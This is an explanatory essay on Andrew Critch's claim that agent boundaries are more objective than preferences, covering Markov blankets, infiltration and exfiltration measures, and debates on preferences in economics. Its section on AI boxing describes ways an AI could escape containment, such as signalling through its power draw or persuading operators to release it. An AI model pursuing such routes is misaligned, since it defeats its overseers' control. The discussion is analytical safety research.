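# Whether boundaries between agents are more objective than their preferences

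## What is meant by a boundary, a preference and an objective fact

Theories of rational choice usually describe an agent by its preferences. The agent ranks possible outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks higher. Another approach describes an agent by its boundary, the layer that most things must cross to get in or out, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. Researchers in AI safety and in the theory of what an agent is disagree about whether an agent's boundary is more objective than its preferences. The answer affects how anyone could find the agents in a system that nobody has labelled in advance.

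The dispute goes back to one sentence by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum of 14 December 2022. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) restates a list of problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) in terms of boundaries. One is AI boxing, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few restricted output channels. Some people had proposed that a well-aligned AI would need no box, since it would stay put simply because humans preferred it. Critch advised defining the box by the flow of information instead. He wrote that boundaries are "more objective in that they are (often) inter-subjectively observable", since observers can check them by counting bits of mutual information between variables. He called preferences subjective, and observable only indirectly, through behaviour.

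Critch wrote "often", so he did not claim that any observer can identify every boundary. In the same post, he separately claimed that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and probably describe the real divisions in the world better, at least for the purpose of a good working relationship between humanity and AI. That claim could be false even if the claim about objectivity is true. For example, readers agree more easily on a novel's page count than on its theme, but that doesn't make the page count more fundamental.

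Critch's everyday examples of boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) are a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. These differ a good deal. A cell maintains its own membrane, a fence stops the neighbours but not their smoke or music, and long stretches of a border may consist only of a line on a map and the habits of the people who respect it. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* identifies the common element as a layer of some kind of stuff that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively, and is not just a judgement of the living system itself. The layer need not occupy its own region of space.

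Critch calls the inside of the system its viscera (V) and everything beyond the boundary the environment (E). The boundary has a passive part (P), which carries influence inward as perceptions, and an active part (A), which carries influence outward as actions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* includes the example of a light shining in someone's eyes. The light activates the eyes, which send information to the brain. In the other direction, a thought reaches other people through words and movements. Some influence bypasses these channels. An airborne virus can affect a person who cannot control or prevent it, and brain waves spread faintly into the surroundings. So a boundary is the part of a system that carries *nearly* all influence between inside and outside. Critch's technical term for it is an "approximate directed Markov blanket", which relies on some information theory.

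### Counting bits

A bit is the information gained from an answer that halves the remaining probability. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) gives the example of two coloured marbles. Learning that neither is blue leaves a quarter of the probability, which is the same as halving it twice, so this answer provides 2 bits.

Entropy is the average number of bits that an observer gains by learning the value of a variable. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

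H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) calculates that one flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three flips have 3 bits, and a flip of a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) interprets entropy as the average number of yes/no questions an observer needs to ask to learn the outcome, which is one for a fair coin and none for a coin that always lands heads.

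Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X after the observer learns Y. If Alice flips a fair coin and Bob writes down the result, the coin and the note share 1 bit. If Bob gets it wrong one time in ten, they share 0.53 bits. Two coins that Alice and Bob flip separately share none. The measure is symmetric, so the note tells as much about the coin as the coin about the note, and the number alone does not reveal which of them influenced the other.

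Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that one variable still tells about another once the observer knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Suppose Bob and Carol both write down the result of Alice's coin flip correctly. Their notes have 1 bit of mutual information, but 0 bits for someone who has already seen the coin, because neither note adds anything. Knowing a third variable can also increase mutual information. Two independent fair coins have none, but if you know whether they match, you can work out one from the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

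### Markov chains and Markov blankets

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain in which each variable is the world's complete state at a given time, so the future depends on the past only through the present.

Three variables are enough to show how the middle of a chain separates its ends. A fair coin lies in a closed room, showing heads or tails (X). A clerk in the room reports the result by text message (M) and is wrong one time in ten. Someone outside copies the message into a ledger (Y) and independently makes an error one time in ten. The coin and the message share 0.53 bits of information. The coin and the ledger share only 0.32 bits, because the two kinds of error compound and make the ledger wrong 18% of the time. A further step in a chain can never add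 information about its start. Once an observer has read the message, the ledger provides no more information about the coin, which is written I(X;Y|M) = 0. Statisticians say that M screens off X from Y.

If the wall has a window, the person with the ledger can ignore the message, look at the coin and write down what she sees. The message still carries 0.53 bits about the coin, but someone who knows the message can now learn another 0.47 bits from the ledger, because that information came through the window. Critch measures leaks across a boundary in the same way, as conditional mutual information, and calls them infiltration when they run inward and exfiltration when they run outward.

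A Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988, is a set of variables that, once their values are known, makes a given variable statistically independent of everything else in the system. The message is a Markov blanket for the coin in the room without a window, but not in the room with one. Critch applies the idea to a whole organism, whose inside and outside should be almost independent of each other once the state of the boundary is known. In his phrase, "approximate" allows for small leaks, and "directed" means that the inward and outward channels can be told apart. Much of the later criticism is aimed at defining a boundary as a Markov blanket, because this equates a physical thing, such as a membrane, with a set of variables under some assignment of probabilities.

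### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". If Ann prefers tea to coffee, she does not also prefer coffee to tea. If she ranks them equally, she is indifferent between them. Theorists commonly also require preferences to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that an agent who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, also ranks tea at least as high as water. Real people violate both conditions. For example, someone's preferences are incomplete if they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

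A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Some patterns of preference can't be represented this way. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, the number for A would have to be higher than itself. A dealer can also exploit her by charging ten cents for each swap and repeating the cycle until she runs out of money.

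Where a utility function does exist, it is not unique. If all that is known is that Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 describe her as well as 100, 2, 1. Her choices between gambles can narrow this down. If she is indifferent between a sure coffee and an even chance of tea or water, then the number for coffee has to lie halfway between the others. Even so, the zero point and the size of the unit stay open, as they do for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two observers may therefore write down different utility functions for Ann without disagreeing about her at all. (Philosophers and economists also dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or just a pattern in what an agent chooses.)

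### Subjective and objective

Critch's sentence sets "subjective" against "objective", and both words are ambiguous in ways that affect whether the sentence is true.

"Subjective" may mean *belonging to a subject*. Pains, itches and thoughts exist only if some person or animal has them. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, called them ontologically subjective, in contrast to mountains and molecules. Preferences are subjective in this sense almost by definition, since every preference is some agent's. But "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a statement about Ann that can be false, even if "Tea is better than coffee" may be only an evaluation.

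"Subjective" may also mean *depending on the observer*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* repeats John Locke's example of someone who holds one hand in ice water and the other in hot water, then puts both into tepid water, which feels hot to the first hand and cold to the second. Whether the water "is cold" in that sense depends on who is feeling it. Money depends on observers in a different way. A piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only if people regard it as one; nothing in its physics or chemistry makes it one. Searle calls such facts observer-relative.

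In looser speech, "subjective" often means only *hard to observe from outside*. Pains are the usual example here too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* reports that people often think of them as private and as known with special authority by the person who has them. But a fact can be hard to observe without being about anyone's mind, such as how a coin landed in a locked box. A preference can also be easy to observe, as when everyone in the room can see that a toddler prefers the red cup to the blue one.

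A headache is subjective in some of these senses but not in others. Suppose Maria has a headache and her colleague thinks she is pretending. The headache belongs to a subject and is hard to observe from outside, but it does not depend on the observer. The colleague is wrong, and Maria's head would hurt even if nobody had wondered about it. The headache does depend on Maria's feeling it, but her feeling it is the fact in question, not an opinion about that fact. Searle makes the corresponding point about money. A bill is money only relative to people's attitudes, but people have those attitudes regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

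"Objective" also has more than one meaning. A fact is *observer-independent* if it holds whatever any observer believes, wants or chooses to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes objective qualities as those that stay constant when the perspective changes. For example, a room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature is the same for both. Searle's quick test is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Gravity passes this test. Searle calls the test only rough-and-ready because of cases like Maria's headache, which fails it despite being observer-independent.

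A fact is *intersubjectively observable* if different observers who look will reach the same answer. Two people who argue about whether the weather is chilly will both read 20°C off a working thermometer. *Objectivity* (2026), a text on reliability in scientific method, points out that this kind of agreement requires observers to accept and apply the same criteria. Searle has doubts about the whole notion and writes that he has never seen a clear explanation of "intersubjectivity". But the narrow version, in which separate observers look and then compare answers, is clear enough to test.

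Observers can agree on a fact that depends on people's attitudes, and a fact can be independent of attitudes even if observers have no way to agree on it. Everyone agrees that a twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars, but its value depends on people's attitudes. If a coin is tossed inside a locked box and someone melts down the box before opening it, the coin had landed one way or the other, but no observer can now find out which. Agreement is still evidence that a claim is true, because two people who make mistakes independently are unlikely to make the same one, though another observer could always disagree.

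Critch ties "more objective" to intersubjective observability in the sentence itself, so his claim is mainly about what observers can check. The comparative "more" fits this reading, because a check can succeed for more or fewer observers and with more or less effort. He doesn't explain "subjective" in this way. If it means only that preferences belong to subjects, the claim is uncontroversial, but the headache example shows that preferences can still be facts. If it means that an agent's preferences depend on who is looking, the claim is much stronger. The remark about behaviour does not establish it, because something that observers can only infer may still exist independently of them.

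There are three positions on whether boundaries are more objective than preferences. Critch holds that they are, because observers can often check a boundary by counting bits but have to infer a preference from behaviour. Others reply that preferences are facts about the world just as boundaries are, even where they are harder to see. The third position is that boundaries also depend on the observer's choices. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* called the edge of an agent "a subjective line that we draw in the sand", and was told that it is not subjective, or at least not straightforwardly so.

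## The case that boundaries are more objective

Critch came to boundaries through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the first post of his series (LessWrong Curated Podcast, 2022), he argued that most formal descriptions of rational agents leave out boundaries, which living systems need and have to maintain. The plan in *«Boundaries» Sequence* is to move from this gap in game theory to AI alignment and then to risks to humanity's survival.

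His claim that boundaries are more objective than preferences relies on a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that doesn't mention preferences. Under this definition, a living system is

- (a) a part of the world, with
- (b) a boundary that approximately separates its viscera, in terms of cause and effect, from the rest of the world, where
- (c) the boundary has active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry influence inward, and
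- (d) the boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four of these conditions true.

Condition (d) refers to itself, and Critch admits that this is somewhat circular. He finds the combination interesting because systems that act to preserve themselves tend to last longer, so the world contains more of them.

### Dividing the world into four parts

The definition starts from Critch's Markov chain of world states, each written W. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, W is the complete state of the world, including the living system itself, rather than anyone's simplified model of it. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current one. Together with probabilities for the starting state, it assigns a probability to every possible history of the world. The model treats time as a single sequence of discrete steps, so it ignores relativity and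 quantum mechanics. Critch left them out knowingly and doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

The next step is a factoring, which splits each world state into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment (V, A, P and E). The split has to be bijective, meaning that each world state matches exactly one combination of the four parts and each combination matches exactly one world state. This requirement rules out omissions and double counting. For example, if a split of a pond with a cell in it leaves out the electric charge on the cell's membrane, two worlds that differ only in that charge will have the same description. If it lists one receptor under both V and P, some combinations will give that receptor two contradictory states, and no world will match them.

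A feature of the boundary belongs to A (active) if the viscera mostly control it, and to P (passive) if the environment mostly does. Some features don't fit this well, such as skin temperature, which depends on both blood flow and the weather. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who had developed a related way of dividing agents from their surroundings, commented under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that the active and passive parts might overlap. Critch replied that the Shapley value could assign each feature to one part or the other. This method from game theory divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. It would assign skin temperature to one part, though perhaps to the other when the weather is more changeable. Critch also conceded that someone has to divide the boundary into fine-grained features before using the method.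 Garrabrant then called the clean split into A and P especially unrealistic and wrote that some parts of a boundary will seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither.

### Counting leaks in both directions

A factoring alone does not make anything a boundary, because an observer could split the world into four arbitrary parts. The test is how much influence goes around the supposed boundary instead of through it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* measures inward leaks as

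Infiltration = Agg I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P),

where a prime marks the next time step and Agg combines the values from all the steps into one number.

Suppose an observer already knows the current state of the viscera and of both parts of the boundary. Infiltration is the number of bits that the current state of the environment would add to what she can predict about the next state of the viscera and the active boundary. If infiltration is zero, everything the environment contributes to that next state already shows in the passive boundary. The left side of the formula omits P′, the next state of the passive boundary, because the environment is supposed to affect it.

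The formula for outward leaks swaps the roles:

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E).

Exfiltration measures how much knowing the viscera would help an observer who already knows the boundary and the environment predict the next state of the environment and the passive boundary. The measure leaves out the system's next actions, A′, because the viscera are supposed to affect them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* links exfiltration to privacy. If someone's thoughts reach other people only through what she chooses to say and do, exfiltration is zero.

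Critch allows several ways to combine the steps, such as an average, an average that gives later steps less weight, or the maximum. The choice can matter a lot. A wall that leaks one bit in one step out of a thousand has an infiltration of 0.001 by the average and 1 by the maximum.

### A boundary with a hole in it

A very small world shows how the formulas work. The environment (E) is a fair coin that someone flips afresh at each step. A sensor (P) shows how the coin landed one step ago. A memory (V) copies what the sensor showed one step ago, and a lamp (A) signals what the memory held one step ago. In symbols, P′ = E, V′ = P and A′ = V. If the sensor, memory and lamp all start at tails, the first five steps might look like this:

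| Step | Environment (E) | Sensor (P) | Memory (V) | Lamp (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | tails | tails |
| 2 | tails | heads | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | tails | heads | tails |
| 4 | heads | tails | tails | heads |
| 5 | tails | heads | tails | tails |

The result from step 1, heads, reaches the sensor at step 2, the memory at step 3 and the lamp at step 4. It never bypasses the sensor, so infiltration is zero.

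Now suppose the wall around the memory has a hole. At each step the memory still copies the sensor with probability 1 − q, but with probability q it copies the environment's coin directly. An observer who knows V, A and P wants to predict V′ and A′. The lamp is easy, since it will show what the memory holds now. The memory's next state will differ from the sensor only if the copy comes through the hole, which has probability q, and the coin differs from the sensor, which has probability one half. So it will differ with probability q/2, and her uncertainty is h(q/2) bits, where

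h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

Then someone tells her how the environment's coin has landed. Half the time it matches the sensor, and she knows what the memory will hold, whichever of the two it copies. The other half of the time she still doesn't know which one it will copy, and her uncertainty is h(q). On average she is left with h(q)/2 bits, so the coin has told her

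Infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

Infiltration is 0 bits at q = 0, about 0.05 at q = 0.1, about 0.31 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1, where the memory ignores the sensor and copies every coin directly. The value is the same at every step, so the average and the maximum are equal. Exfiltration is zero for every q, because the sensor's next state depends only on the current coin and the next coin is a fresh flip, so the memory carries no information about either. The two measures therefore show that the hole lets information in but not out.

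The example also shows that an observer has to take the sensor into account to measure infiltration. At q = 0.1, the plain mutual information between the coin and the memory's next state is only 0.007 bits, about a seventh of the infiltration. Without looking at the sensor, an observer can't distinguish information that came through the hole from information that came the normal way. So Critch's remark about "counting bits of mutual information" has to refer to conditional mutual information, which requires a record of the boundary as well as of the two sides.

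The observer also has to look often enough. If she records this world only at every second step, each coin goes straight from the environment to the memory in her notes, with no sensor reading in between. She will count a full bit of infiltration even at q = 0, when there is no hole. In this example, the length of the time step determines whether she finds a perfect boundary or none. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests that later work could add a parameter for this length but does not treat it as crucial.

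### Decisions that keep the boundary in place

Condition (d) introduces decisions through a decision rule, which takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule does not use the environment's state, although the system's true behaviour may depend on it. The rule therefore describes the system as if the environment could affect it only through the passive boundary. In the coin world without a hole, the rule is to copy the sensor into the memory and the memory into the lamp.

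*«Boundaries», Part 3a* sets few limits on what a decision rule may contain. The rule could be a neural network, or a procedure that updates its beliefs on the evidence and then picks an action that nearly maximises some utility function. Critch thinks it more realistic that living systems satisfice, meaning they accept any option that is good enough. The definition therefore allows a decision rule to include preferences but does not require it to.

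The description error measures how badly a rule predicts what the system will do. Critch offers two versions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one prediction into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. Any measure will do as long as it is zero exactly when the rule matches the system's true behaviour. A rule with no description error at any time implies zero infiltration, because information about the environment can't improve a prediction that is already perfect without it.

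In the coin world with q = 0.1, the best rule by KL divergence is that the memory will match the sensor 95% of the time. Its error is about 0.05 bits, the same as the infiltration, because the smallest KL error that any rule can reach always equals the infiltration at that step. The simpler rule that the memory always copies the sensor has an infinite KL error, since it gives zero probability to a mismatch, which sometimes happens. By the Wasserstein distance, with heads and tails one unit apart, its error is only 0.05.

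A small description error means only that the rule predicts the system's decisions well, not that the decisions are good. For example, the simple rule "fly towards any bright light" accurately describes a moth until it reaches a candle and burns. After that the rule describes nothing, because the moth no longer has a boundary separating its inside from the outside.

Critch therefore asks whether a rule stays a good fit over a stretch of time. This requires that infiltration stay low throughout, and that the system's own choices not ruin the rule's accuracy, either now or later. If both hold, the system's decisions preserve the four conditions that define it. The environment has a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next P and E from the current A, P and E. It works well if exfiltration stays low and the surroundings are hospitable enough, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests that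 this could define what it means for a living system to have a niche. An organism needs both rules to keep working if it is to survive. (Whether self-preserving choices smuggle goals back into the definition is a separate question.)

Critch tried to keep any particular goal out of his account of boundaries. The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already described living systems in a similar way, which he called active inference, and a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston has almost the same four-part diagram. But the book assumes that each system minimises a quantity called free energy, which roughly means that it tries to avoid surprising observations. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls this assumption a crucial mistake. Many organisms settle for good enough and don't minimise anything. Organisms can also strike bargains that save energy and spend it on their own goals. And Critch thinks it more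 likely that living things exist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise.

### From the definition to the claim

Critch's argument that boundaries are more objective than preferences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The formulas for infiltration and exfiltration use only probability and causation. They contain no term for what anyone wants.
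2. Observers with different values can therefore examine the same system and arrive at the same number of bits.
3. Preferences lie behind the boundary. Others see only behaviour, which comes out through the active boundary, and have to infer the preferences from it.
4. So boundaries are easier to point at than preferences.

Critch's phrase "easier to point at" shows why the argument matters to him. Anyone who wants an AI system to respect something first has to specify what it is.

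The coin world gives the argument some support. Without a hole, the lamp shows every flip three steps late. One observer may think the system wants to report the coin truthfully, and another that it wants nothing and only passes signals along. The record fits both descriptions, however long it gets, but both observers will count zero infiltration.

The third premise proves less than it seems to, because the viscera are also behind the boundary and both formulas include them. An observer can't calculate infiltration without some record of V. This is easy to get in the coin world, where the lamp reveals each state of the memory one step later, but a person's actions reveal far less about her brain. An outside observer would have to look inside the brain or infer its state from behaviour, just as he would to find her preferences. Once he has a full record, he can estimate the bits from how often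 each combination occurs, but to find a preference he also needs a theory of how this system's wants lead to what it does.

The second premise is also conditional, because the observers will agree on the count only if they use the same factoring and the same history distribution.

Critch qualifies his claim with more than the word "often". *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls the meaning of boundaries "(relatively) objective", and in the first post of the series Critch wrote only that a boundary is not *entirely* a subjective judgement of the living system. His range of examples shows why he needed these qualifications. Critch (2023) defined boundaries to include separations in abstract spaces as well as physical ones, and his examples include a firewall around a local computer network and a lasting separation between two social groups. A network administrator can log every packet that crosses a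 firewall, but no one has a comparable log for two groups of people who avoid each other.

Critch was less careful in claiming that boundaries are more *fundamental* than preferences. He wrote that Part 3a was meant to show this, but it shows only that one can define a boundary without mentioning preferences. Decision theorists have long defined preferences as rankings of outcomes without mentioning boundaries, so Part 3a doesn't settle which is more fundamental. Critch could reply that a ranking has to belong to some agent, and that someone first has to say which part of the world the agent is.

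### Boundaries as a way to contain AI

The claim applies most directly to AI boxing. An engineer can treat an AI system's inner workings as V, its permitted output channel as A, its inputs as P and everything else as E. Boxing then requires exfiltration to be close to zero, so that what the AI computes affects the outside only through the permitted channel. If the system can also send signals by varying how much electricity it draws, exfiltration is above zero regardless of anyone's preferences.

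A box that relies on human preferences is weaker in one way, because preferences can change. Critch points out that beliefs have good rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, but preferences have no comparable rules. He describes letting someone else change your preferences as opening a boundary. If an AI stays in its box only because its operators want it there, it could persuade them to want something else and then get out without going against their wishes. A limit on exfiltration stays the same when the operators change their minds.

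However, such a limit does not stop the AI from persuading people, because a manipulative message sent through the permitted channel adds nothing to exfiltration. Critch deals with manipulation by drawing another boundary, around the human. In his account of corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, the AI has to open its own boundary so that people can shut it down or rewrite its code. It also must not interfere with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that make them less able to decide whether to correct it. The requirement is sensible, but counting bits alone can't enforce it, because honest advice and manipulation both come in through the eyes and ears.

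Critch also uses boundaries to limit what a helpful system may do. In his example, you let an electrician into your home to repair a thermostat. If he hacks the thermostat so that it emails your mother from your account and asks her to bring wire cutters, he has worked only on electrical equipment and may even be trying to finish the job. But he has used a channel you never opened to him. If he overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and jokes about it, he has also gone slightly beyond his job, but hardly anyone would mind. Critch gives this as a reason to define boundaries as approximate.

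### Boundaries as a shared reference point in bargaining

Critch also expects boundaries to have a special role when agents bargain, mainly because different observers can see them. This reasoning draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. If two people must meet in an unfamiliar town but haven't agreed where, both may go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious choice is now called a Schelling point.

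*«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests that respect for boundaries could be a Schelling point for living systems in general. Critch labels this as speculation, though he thinks there may be a theorem to prove. He reasons that agents will more easily agree on a preference they can state in terms they all understand, such as mutual information and causation. If a hundred strangers settled next to each other, one of them might want every garden to have roses, but few of the others would guess this or care about it. All of them could think of a rule to stay out of each other's gardens and see when someone broke it.

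Critch calls respect for boundaries a special kind of preference, one whose meaning others can check. So in this argument, the contrast that matters in bargaining is between preferences about things everyone can observe and preferences about things only one party understands or cares about.

The rule also can't forbid every crossing. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. This crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it, as long as Bailey's decision rule was still working and led Bailey to open up. An observer therefore needs to know Bailey's decision rule, as well as how many bits crossed, to tell a violation from a harmless crossing. The decision rule is harder to check than the number of bits, and for people, checking it comes close to asking whether they consented.

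*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* follows up Critch's suggestion and concludes that boundaries have the same structure as norms of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who betrays now may suffer for it later. The post borrows a case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which someone wants $500 to $800 for a used computer and the buyer will pay $400 to $600. Any price between $500 and $600 suits both. If the buyer could read the seller's mind, she would offer $500, and if the seller could read hers, he would ask for $600, so each has a reason to keep exfiltration low.

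A commenter under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* doubted that boundaries are fixed enough to serve as a starting point for coordination. A baby grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries over many years, and a dying person may lose them gradually. Infiltration and exfiltration can describe such changes because they are measured in bits and come in degrees. But a rule that forbids violations has to specify whose boundaries count, and the measure doesn't provide a threshold for deciding that.

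### What the bargaining argument offers weak parties

A participant in a later online discussion of Critch's definition objected that a norm can be useful between powerful parties without protecting weak ones. Agents who can help or harm each other have reason to settle on boundaries as a shared concept, but this gives them no reason to respect the autonomy of someone whom none of them needs, fears or cares about. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same limitation, because a player cooperates in it partly to avoid retaliation. A party that can't retaliate lacks this protection, so others may violate its boundary even if they can all see exactly where it is.

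This objection matters for AI safety because humanity could become the weaker party. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a more hopeful example, the Belmont Report, which is an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. Critch regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report requires it to respect the autonomy of the people it studies. So a powerful institution can follow such a norm towards individuals. But research subjects did not obtain this protection by bargaining with laboratories. The US Congress set up the commission that wrote the report after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

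Someone who cares about the weaker party can also use boundaries without relying on bargaining. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) says he wants to formalise rules against harming people or disrespecting their autonomy and, at the most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation. He mainly expects people to help build the AI's model of the world, and thinks a layer of interpretation on top of a neutral causal model could identify the entities with boundaries. Under this approach, the weak party depends on people deciding to write the rule into the system. An objective definition of boundaries would help them state the rule but would not give anyone a motive to adopt it.

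The participant who raised the objection accepted that respect for autonomy can be a value apart from any bargain, but doubted that a technical definition could capture it. They compared this to machine translation, which may be well defined even though nobody can write down the rules, so a system has to learn it. Critch's formulas illustrate the difficulty. If an AI's only instruction were to keep infiltration into every human low, a vaccination would count as a breach because it changes the body without going through the senses, but a flattering lie would not, because the victim hears it.

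## The case that preferences are facts about the world too

A reader of Critch's post replied that his claim felt wrong, though the reader could not quite say why. The reader argued that preferences exist in the world like anything else, and that a system's preferences could be visible to anyone, for example in a program's source code. The reader granted that most preferences are not visible, especially in humans, so others have to infer them from behaviour, which includes what people say they want.

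The reader also conceded much of Critch's claim. A boundary is usually evident from the outside, even if it hides what happens inside. If nobody can see a preference directly, it is probably inside some boundary, which is then easier to detect and verify than the preference. For example, a passer-by can see the walls of a house without learning whether the owner wants to sell it.

On this view, boundaries and preferences are the same kind of fact and differ only in how easily people can observe them. Suppose a travel program ranks flights by price and breaks ties by arrival time. Anyone with the source code can read the ranking, and two readers who want different things from a flight will find the same ranking. If the company then withdraws the code, customers see only the recommendations and have to infer the ranking from them. The ranking is now harder to observe, but it hasn't changed,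 and it doesn't depend on what any customer believes about it.

Boundaries can be hidden too. If a criminal secretly takes control of ten thousand computers, there is a boundary between the computers he controls and all the others. That boundary may be perfectly sharp, but most owners can't tell which side of it their computer is on.

Critch's "often" allows for such cases, and if his claim is about how easily we can find out about boundaries compared with preferences, it may well hold for most living things. The reader's reply is also easy to make about the travel program, because a programmer wrote its ranking down. Economists have long disputed whether people have anything inside them that corresponds to such a ranking.

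### Mental states or summaries of choices

Economists once explained choices by how much pleasure people expected from each option. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should ask only which option a person ranks higher. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed him, and that he may have changed his mind later.

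Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think Samuelson's approach still has more influence than that, and call it the dominant orthodoxy in some subfields. They define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that re-describe what people do. Mentalism, which they defend, is the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that nobody observes directly, like electrons. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist explains this by his preference for coffee and his belief that Starbucks has some and the office doesn't. A mentalist thinks this explanation identifies something in Franz that led him to go, while a behaviourist thinks it is a compact description of how he tends to act.

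Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.

Dietrich and List reply that sciences keep finding new kinds of evidence. The Higgs boson was once purely theoretical, but physicists can now detect it indirectly. They see no reason in principle why economists should not use what people say, or measurements of their brains, as evidence. They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Linguists, too, once tried to explain language without referring to the mind. Many gave up partly because children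 learning to speak hardly ever make some of the mistakes that random trial and error would produce, which suggests an inner capacity for language that nobody observes.

These comparisons show that a theory of preferences can refer to something hidden, but not that the hidden thing exists. To show that it exists, we would need a single preference to explain more than the choices we inferred it from. A preference for tea could do this if it explained what Ann orders, what she says she likes and why she is annoyed when the tea runs out.

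Defining preferences as choices also has problems. If Ann orders coffee because she wrongly believes that the café has no tea, her order doesn't show that she prefers coffee to tea. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket holder, who prefers winning to losing.

If mentalism is right, Critch is correct that others observe preferences only indirectly, but the same is true of electrons, and few people would call electrons subjective. If behaviourism is right, preferences are patterns in what an agent does, not something hidden behind its boundary, and anyone who can see the agent's actions can record them. Preferences might then be even easier to observe than infiltration, because measuring infiltration requires a record of the viscera.

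The version of behaviourism that treats preferences as just useful constructs does help Critch. Two economists could then describe the same choices with different constructs, and neither would be wrong, so preferences would depend on the observer in a way that electrons do not. But this version doesn't fit well with Critch's own description of preferences as observable only indirectly, through behaviour, which suggests there is something behind the behaviour to observe.

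*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* denies that a sharp line separates the two camps. It criticizes functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. It argues that their hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs would produce which outputs. If Ann's preference for tea is just whatever makes her pick tea in the right circumstances, a complete list of what she would pick in each circumstance seems to give the same information. Even if this is correct, the preference is still a fact about Ann. She may be disposed to pick tea in a café she never visits, just as sugar is soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water.

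### What choices leave open

Critch gets better support from the limits on what anyone can infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer infers what someone wants from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random noise. Real people make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to work out two unknowns at once:

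- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. It represents what the person wants.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which states what the person will do in every situation. It represents all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

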